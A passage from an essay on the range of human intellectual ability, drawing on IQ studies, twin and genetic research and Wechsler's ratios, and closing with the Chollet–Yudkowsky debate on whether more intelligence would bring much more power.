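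The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) left better evidence, because he wrote his results down. He taught himself from a book that listed thousands of theorems with hardly any proofs, and he failed his college exams because he neglected every other subject. In 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras, he sent pages of his own results to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. Some were already known and a few were wrong, but others were unlike anything Hardy had seen. Hardy later rated mathematicians for natural talent, giving himself 25, his collaborator J. E. Littlewood 30, David Hilbert 80 and Ramanujan 100.

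Mathematicians can still check Ramanujan's theorems, unlike Goldstine's anecdote. But Ramanujan's life also shows how much luck affects who is counted as a genius. If Hardy had thrown away his letter, few people outside Madras would have heard of him. Schooling matters too. Hsu thinks adults differed more in tested ability in past centuries than they do now, because a few people had books and tutors and most had neither. On that view, part of the gap in ability between Newton and his neighbours came from education.

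### Scientists and gifted children who took tests

The psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent American scientists for her book *The Making of a Scientist* (1952), among them the chemist Linus Pauling and the geneticist Sewall Wright. Hsu puts their median at about four standard deviations above average on both verbal and mathematical tests. Roe's own rough conversions to IQ gave medians of 166 for verbal ability, 154 for mathematical and 137 for spatial. The lowest verbal score was 121, a level that about one person in twelve reaches. She did not give the physicists the mathematical test because it was too easy for them.

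Roe's subjects were already eminent and had agreed to sit the tests, so they were not a random sample, although Hsu calls them one. The results show that eminent scientists tend to score very high, but estimating how often high scorers become eminent would require finding the high scorers first.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a college entrance exam for students five years older. Ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish between children in the top 1%, but the SAT is hard enough to do so. The researchers then followed the children into middle age. In the comparison Hsu cites, everyone was in the top 1% for their age, and those in the highest-scoring group were much more likely than those in the lowest to earn doctorates, publish, gain tenure at research universities and obtain patents.

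Hsu says the top group scored at the one-in-10,000 level or above. If it was the top quarter of the top 1%, as its label "Q4" suggests, the cut-off would be nearer one in 400, an IQ of about 142. The study also followed 320 young people who did reach the one-in-10,000 level in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, 44% of them had doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans.

So the advantage of a higher score continues to at least 3.7 SDs above average, which counts against the idea that scores stop mattering beyond an IQ of about 120. The study can't show whether the advantage continues to six SDs, because no participant was known to score that high. Children who enter a talent search also tend to have ambitious parents and schools, but this affects the results less when entrants are compared with each other.

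Childhood IQ tests miss some people who later excel. In the 1920s Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, set out to follow California's brightest children. His team tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys and turned both away because their scores were too low. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Alvarez was one of Roe's 64 scientists.

Child prodigies, who perform at an adult level before about the age of ten, are a different group from children with high IQ scores. Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach tested eight prodigies in 2012. Their IQs ranged from 108 to 147, but all eight were in the top 1% for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Ruthsatz's team later studied 18 prodigies and found average IQs of 140 for those in mathematics, 129 in music and 108 in art. Both samples were tiny, and the researchers knew about the children because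 they were already famous. Still, the results suggest that some exceptional early gifts depend on a narrow strength. This gives some support to Bishop's suspicion that people with extraordinary skill may have uneven abilities, though von Neumann's talents seem to have been unusually broad.

### Young stars and adult stars

Terence Tao was a prodigy and became one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, while Charles Darwin seemed unremarkable as a boy. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) examines which pattern is more common. It reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. In most of these fields, nearly 90% of the early stars and adult stars were different people.

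The 90% figure depends on how the overlap is counted. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as adults, and 72% of the adult internationals had not been junior internationals. So out of 100 junior internationals, 18 also compete internationally as adults. Those 18 are 28% of the adult group, so that group has about 64 members. The two groups together contain 146 people, of whom 18, or 12%, belong to both and 88% belong to only one.

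The small overlap between junior and adult internationals makes early promise look less useful than it is. Güllich and colleagues also report that junior internationals have about 49 times the odds of other athletes of becoming adult internationals. The overlap is small because more than 99% of young athletes never reach junior championships, and even a low success rate among so many people produces most of the adult stars.

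Their most striking figure for intelligence is that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. In a population of 100,000, those groups would be 1,000 children and 5,000 earners. Even if every one of those children became a top earner, only 20% of the people in either group would be in both. If test scores had nothing to do with pay, about 0.8% would be. The reported overlap of 1% is therefore close to chance, but the overlap would also round to 1% if the top-scoring children were nearly twice as likely as others to earn a top salary. Salary is also a poor measure of ability, since many of the ablest people choose research.

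A second finding is that the very best adults tended to be behind the next best early on. The 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impact early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. At 14, chess players who later reached the world's top three were 62 rating points behind those who later ranked fourth to tenth. At their peak they were 48 points ahead, which means winning about 57% of the available points in a match. This comparison involves only 24 players. The best performers had also usually practised their own discipline less, and other disciplines more, when young. Güllich and colleagues suggest that trying several fields may help people find the one that suits them, teach them to learn better, or protect them from injury and burnout.

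They consider whether this is a statistical illusion, and answer that including only people near the top shrinks differences and weakens correlations, but should not by itself make a positive correlation negative. That is correct, but another kind of selection could reverse the sign. Suppose an academy admits anyone whose head start and lasting talent add up to at least 10 points. A child with a head start of 4 needs only 6 points of talent to get in, while a child with none needs 10. If adult rank then depends on talent alone, the academy's late starters will rank higher on average, even though a head start harmed nobody.

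The review is about achievement, which requires the right field, training and opportunities as well as ability. A list of the world's greatest achievers therefore probably omits many of the most able people, so it is a poor record of how able people have been.

### Whether very high scorers are a separate kind

If geniuses owed their ability to something that ordinary people lack altogether, they would reveal little about what ordinary genetic variants could do in combination. The psychologist David Lykken made the best-known case for such a difference. He pointed out that geniuses often come from undistinguished families, and proposed that they have rare combinations of genes that work only as a complete set. He called this emergenesis. A child rarely inherits a whole set, so a genius's parents and siblings would be unremarkable.

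Siblings of people with severe intellectual disability have an average IQ near 100, because severe disability usually comes from a new mutation or some other event that affects one child. Siblings of people with mild disability average about 85, because mild disability is mostly the low end of the ordinary spread of IQ.

Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking positively*, looked for the same pattern among high scorers. Sweden tested nearly all its 18-year-old men for military service, and the researchers found about 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins among 3 million conscripts. They looked up the scores of brothers of everyone in the top 5%, a group with an average IQ of about 130.

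| Relation to a man with an IQ of about 130 | Average IQ |
|---|---|
| Identical twin | 121 |
| Fraternal twin | 114 |
| Other brother | 112 |
| Unrelated man | 100 |

The brothers of high scorers were well above average, so high ability, unlike severe disability, runs in families. If high ability depended on combinations of genes that work only as a set, identical twins would be more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. The high scorers' identical twins had 70% of their 30-point lead over the average and their fraternal twins had 48%, so there was no sign of such combinations. Genes accounted for about 40% of the lead, or 12 points. *Genetics and intelligence differences* describes an earlier study of 11,000 pairs of twins, which found similar heritability in the top 15% (50%) and in everyone else (55%).

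This evidence has two gaps. People tend to marry partners of similar ability, which makes fraternal twins more alike and could hide some effects of gene combinations. Also, a cutoff of one man in twenty is far below the level of genius. Shakeshaft and colleagues calculate that a country would need 80 million people to have only 200 pairs of twins above the one-in-4,000 level.

DNA studies don't need twins, so they can include people further up the scale. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 people from roughly the top one in 3,300 for intelligence with 3,253 others. The high scorers came from an American talent programme that, like the precocity study, gives a college entrance exam to 12-year-olds. The study found no protein-changing variant with a reliable link to very high intelligence, though it could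 have missed variants with effects too small for it to detect.

High scorers did carry fewer rare variants than the researchers expected. Among 467 rare variants with some hint of a link to intelligence, those more common in the high scorers outnumbered those more common in the comparison group by 3.4 to 1. Chance alone would have given a ratio of 6.4 to 1 because the groups differed in size. Mitchell's account predicts this shortfall if rare variants are mostly faults, although slight differences in ancestry between the groups could also explain it.

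*A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018) compared common genetic variants in 1,238 people from the same part of the scale with those in 8,172 others. The genetic correlation between very high intelligence and ordinary differences in IQ was 0.86. If genius depended on a separate set of genes, the correlation would have been close to zero. A polygenic score based on the comparison also predicted 1.6% of the differences in intelligence among 3,414 ordinary people.

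Very able people seem to be part of the ordinary spread up to about 3.4 SDs. This doesn't favour Hsu over Mitchell, because having more favourable variants than average also means having fewer unfavourable ones. There are no genetic data beyond that level, so Ramanujan or von Neumann could still have had something rare, though the evidence can be explained without it.

### A rank is not an amount

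Spain and colleagues describe their high scorers as having IQs above 170, but if IQ is defined by rank in the population, the top one in 3,300 begins at 151. About 94% of the group, or 1,300 people, had estimated IQs above 170, a level that only one person in 650,000 should reach. Finding 1,300 such people would have required searching about 850 million children, and the United States has about 4 million 12-year-olds. The highest estimate, 214, corresponds to one person in 68 trillion.

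The researchers got these figures from a scale that converts exam scores into IQ points, not by counting how many children score higher. Either the scale sets the highest IQs too high, or very high ability is far more common than a bell curve predicts. No test can settle which, because there are too few people to compare with. The same problem applies to any claim that von Neumann was a particular number of points above everyone else.

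Measures with real units might show how far apart people are. The psychologist David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, collected about ninety such measures in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities* (reviewed under the same title in Stephenson, 1936). He took the second-lowest and second-highest of every 1,000 people and divided the larger measurement by the smaller.

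| Measure | Ratio of second-highest to second-lowest in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ less than they suppose, and that a genius has only slightly more capacity than other very able people, though the difference in what they produce is vast.

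The ratio for height is meaningful because zero centimetres means no height, but an IQ of zero doesn't mean no ability. If testers had set the average IQ at 200 instead of 100 and kept everything else the same, Wechsler's ratio of 2.30 would have been about 1.5. Body temperature has the same problem, and its ratio would have been below 1.01 if he had measured from absolute zero. Eric Turkheimer, a behaviour geneticist, also objects to Wechsler's approach in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*. Wechsler had compared mental capacity to the volume of a container.

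Stephenson made a similar objection using an intelligence test that University College London gave to applicants. A low score was about 50 and a high score about 400, a ratio of 8. With more time and more questions, the ablest applicants would score much higher and the weakest would gain little, so the ratio could be almost anything. He thought Wechsler's small ratios were right for physical traits but not for mental ones.

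Scientific output has a natural zero and natural units. According to AI Impacts, the physicist William Shockley, whom Terman's team had rejected as a boy, found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. He suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a result and writing it up, and that these multiply. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), and an advantage of only 33% at each would produce a tenfold difference. Large gaps in output are therefore compatible with Wechsler's small gaps in capacity.

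Readers replying to tickybob asked whether each standard deviation (SD) adds a fixed amount of ability or multiplies ability by a fixed factor. If the average person has one unit of ability, each SD adds 0.25 units in an additive model and multiplies ability by 1.25 in a multiplicative one.

| SDs above average | Ability if effects add | Ability if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
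| 3 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Everyone has the same rank, and therefore the same IQ, in both models. But a person two SDs above von Neumann's supposed level would be 20% more able than he was in the first model and 56% more able in the second. One reader, niplav, suspected that IQ might be the logarithm of some underlying ability. If so, the genetic evidence that effects add on the IQ scale would fit a mind whose parts' contributions multiply. The evidence of additive effects that matters to Hsu's argument shows how rare a combination of variants would be among people, but not how much more a person with that combination could do.

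### Why nobody far beyond von Neumann has appeared

When a trait follows a bell curve, the highest value rises extremely slowly as the number of people grows, so brains much better than von Neumann's could be possible even though no one has ever had one.

| Number of people | Level that about one of them should reach | As an IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.8 SDs | 171 |
| 100 million | 5.6 SDs | 184 |
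| 8 billion (alive today) | 6.3 SDs | 195 |
| 100 billion (everyone so far) | 6.7 SDs | 201 |
| 8 trillion | 7.3 SDs | 210 |

The average result of many such searches is about a tenth of an SD higher than these figures, because a search occasionally finds someone unusually able. That is why tickybob put the ablest of 10 billion people at about 6.5 SD above the mean. In a population a thousand times larger than today's, the ablest person would be only one SD higher.

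A biological ceiling would therefore be very hard to detect. If ability had no limit anywhere near the human range, the chance that even one of the 100 billion people born so far was eight SDs above average would still be only about one in 16,000. A ceiling at eight SDs would therefore almost certainly make no visible difference. A ceiling at seven SDs would be only slightly easier to detect. Without it, there would still be an 88% chance that nobody had passed seven SDs, so someone who thought the ceiling 50% likely should move only to about 53% on learning that nobody had.

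These figures assume that people would notice someone at seven SDs. Most people who have ever lived could not read, so the most able of them probably left no trace, which makes the lack of a record even weaker evidence that no such person existed.

Even a ceiling at five SDs above the mean could go unnoticed. About 2,300 people alive today should be above that level. If a limit in the brain made them all equally able, a test would still rank them by small differences in luck and practice, and the conversion to IQ would spread them along a bell curve up to 195. Only a measure with real units could show that they were bunched together. The wide range of Putnam scores mentioned earlier doesn't suggest bunching at a ceiling, but the entrants had also trained by very different amounts.

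As the toy model showed earlier, the existence of someone like von Neumann isn't evidence of room above him either.

### Whether great minds achieve enough

By contrast, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, used exceptional people in a 2017 essay to argue against the idea that an AI slightly cleverer than people could quickly improve itself to a far higher level. If people's brains mainly determined what they could do, he wrote, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". Since they don't, he concluded that exceptional intelligence doesn't bring proportionally exceptional power. He thought surroundings mattered more. A clever child raised alone in a jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and a gifted person 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing, in a language of perhaps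 5,000 words.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where he works. He begins with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response to the claim that no such people exist, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These three did solve problems that had defeated everyone else, but they don't refute Chollet, who could say that they still achieved less than their ability would predict.

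But judging whether output is proportional to ability requires a unit of ability, and IQ doesn't have one. If someone six SDs above average has 2.5 times the ability of an average person, as in the additive model, then ten times the output would be more than proportional. The precocity study also found that achievement keeps rising with scores within the top 1%, though it measured doctorates and patents, not control over the world.

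Yudkowsky's main reply is that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. By the earlier reasoning about shared design, it had no large new parts either. Einstein's achievements therefore show what a slight variation on the ordinary brain can do. Similarly, the smartest chimpanzee's inability to build rockets did not show that no primate could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky adds that it's easy to imagine a world in which von Neumann is exactly as impressive as he was and a brain 100 times the size of his could do extraordinary things. Observing von Neumann can't rule that world out.

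This argument answers Chollet's inference, but it doesn't show that such a brain is possible. Yudkowsky says he is only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. A defender of Chollet could point out that small differences between people are some guide to the effect of slightly larger ones. If a step from the top 1% to the top 0.01% brings more doctorates and patents but no transformation, the next step might do the same. That is a fair guess for people one or two standard deviations beyond von Neumann, but a poor one for a brain of a different design.

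Two of Yudkowsky's examples come from games. No human could have worked out the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the world's masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. The best human performance in Go was therefore a bad guide to the best possible one, but AlphaGo Zero was not a biological brain, so its success doesn't show how good one could be. In the other example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on their moves online, with four strong players to advise them. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that many brains don't add up to one better brain, which would make an exceptional individual harder to replace than Chollet suggests. But this was only one game, and voting may be a bad way to choose moves.

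Chollet's emphasis on surroundings also weakens his own argument. If what people achieve depends mainly on their culture, tools and education, the achievements of the most able people are a poor measure of their brains and can't show that better brains would be useless. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should expect technology to be more advanced in 100 years if people have already used every opportunity their surroundings offer. If opportunities remain, a better mind might find them sooner.

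Chollet says in passing that people with very high IQs are more prone to some mental illnesses, and suggests this may be because the brain is near a limit. Yudkowsky accepts the claim for the sake of argument, but replies that unusually clever chimpanzees would probably have more disorders too, even though chimpanzees are not near the limit of intelligence. The claim about mental illness seems to be wrong, at least for moderately high scores. *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) compared 16,137 UK Biobank volunteers who scored at least two standard deviations above average with volunteers nearer the average, and found no greater tendency to mental illness among the high scorers. The cut-off was an IQ of only 130, so the claim remains untested for people like von Neumann.
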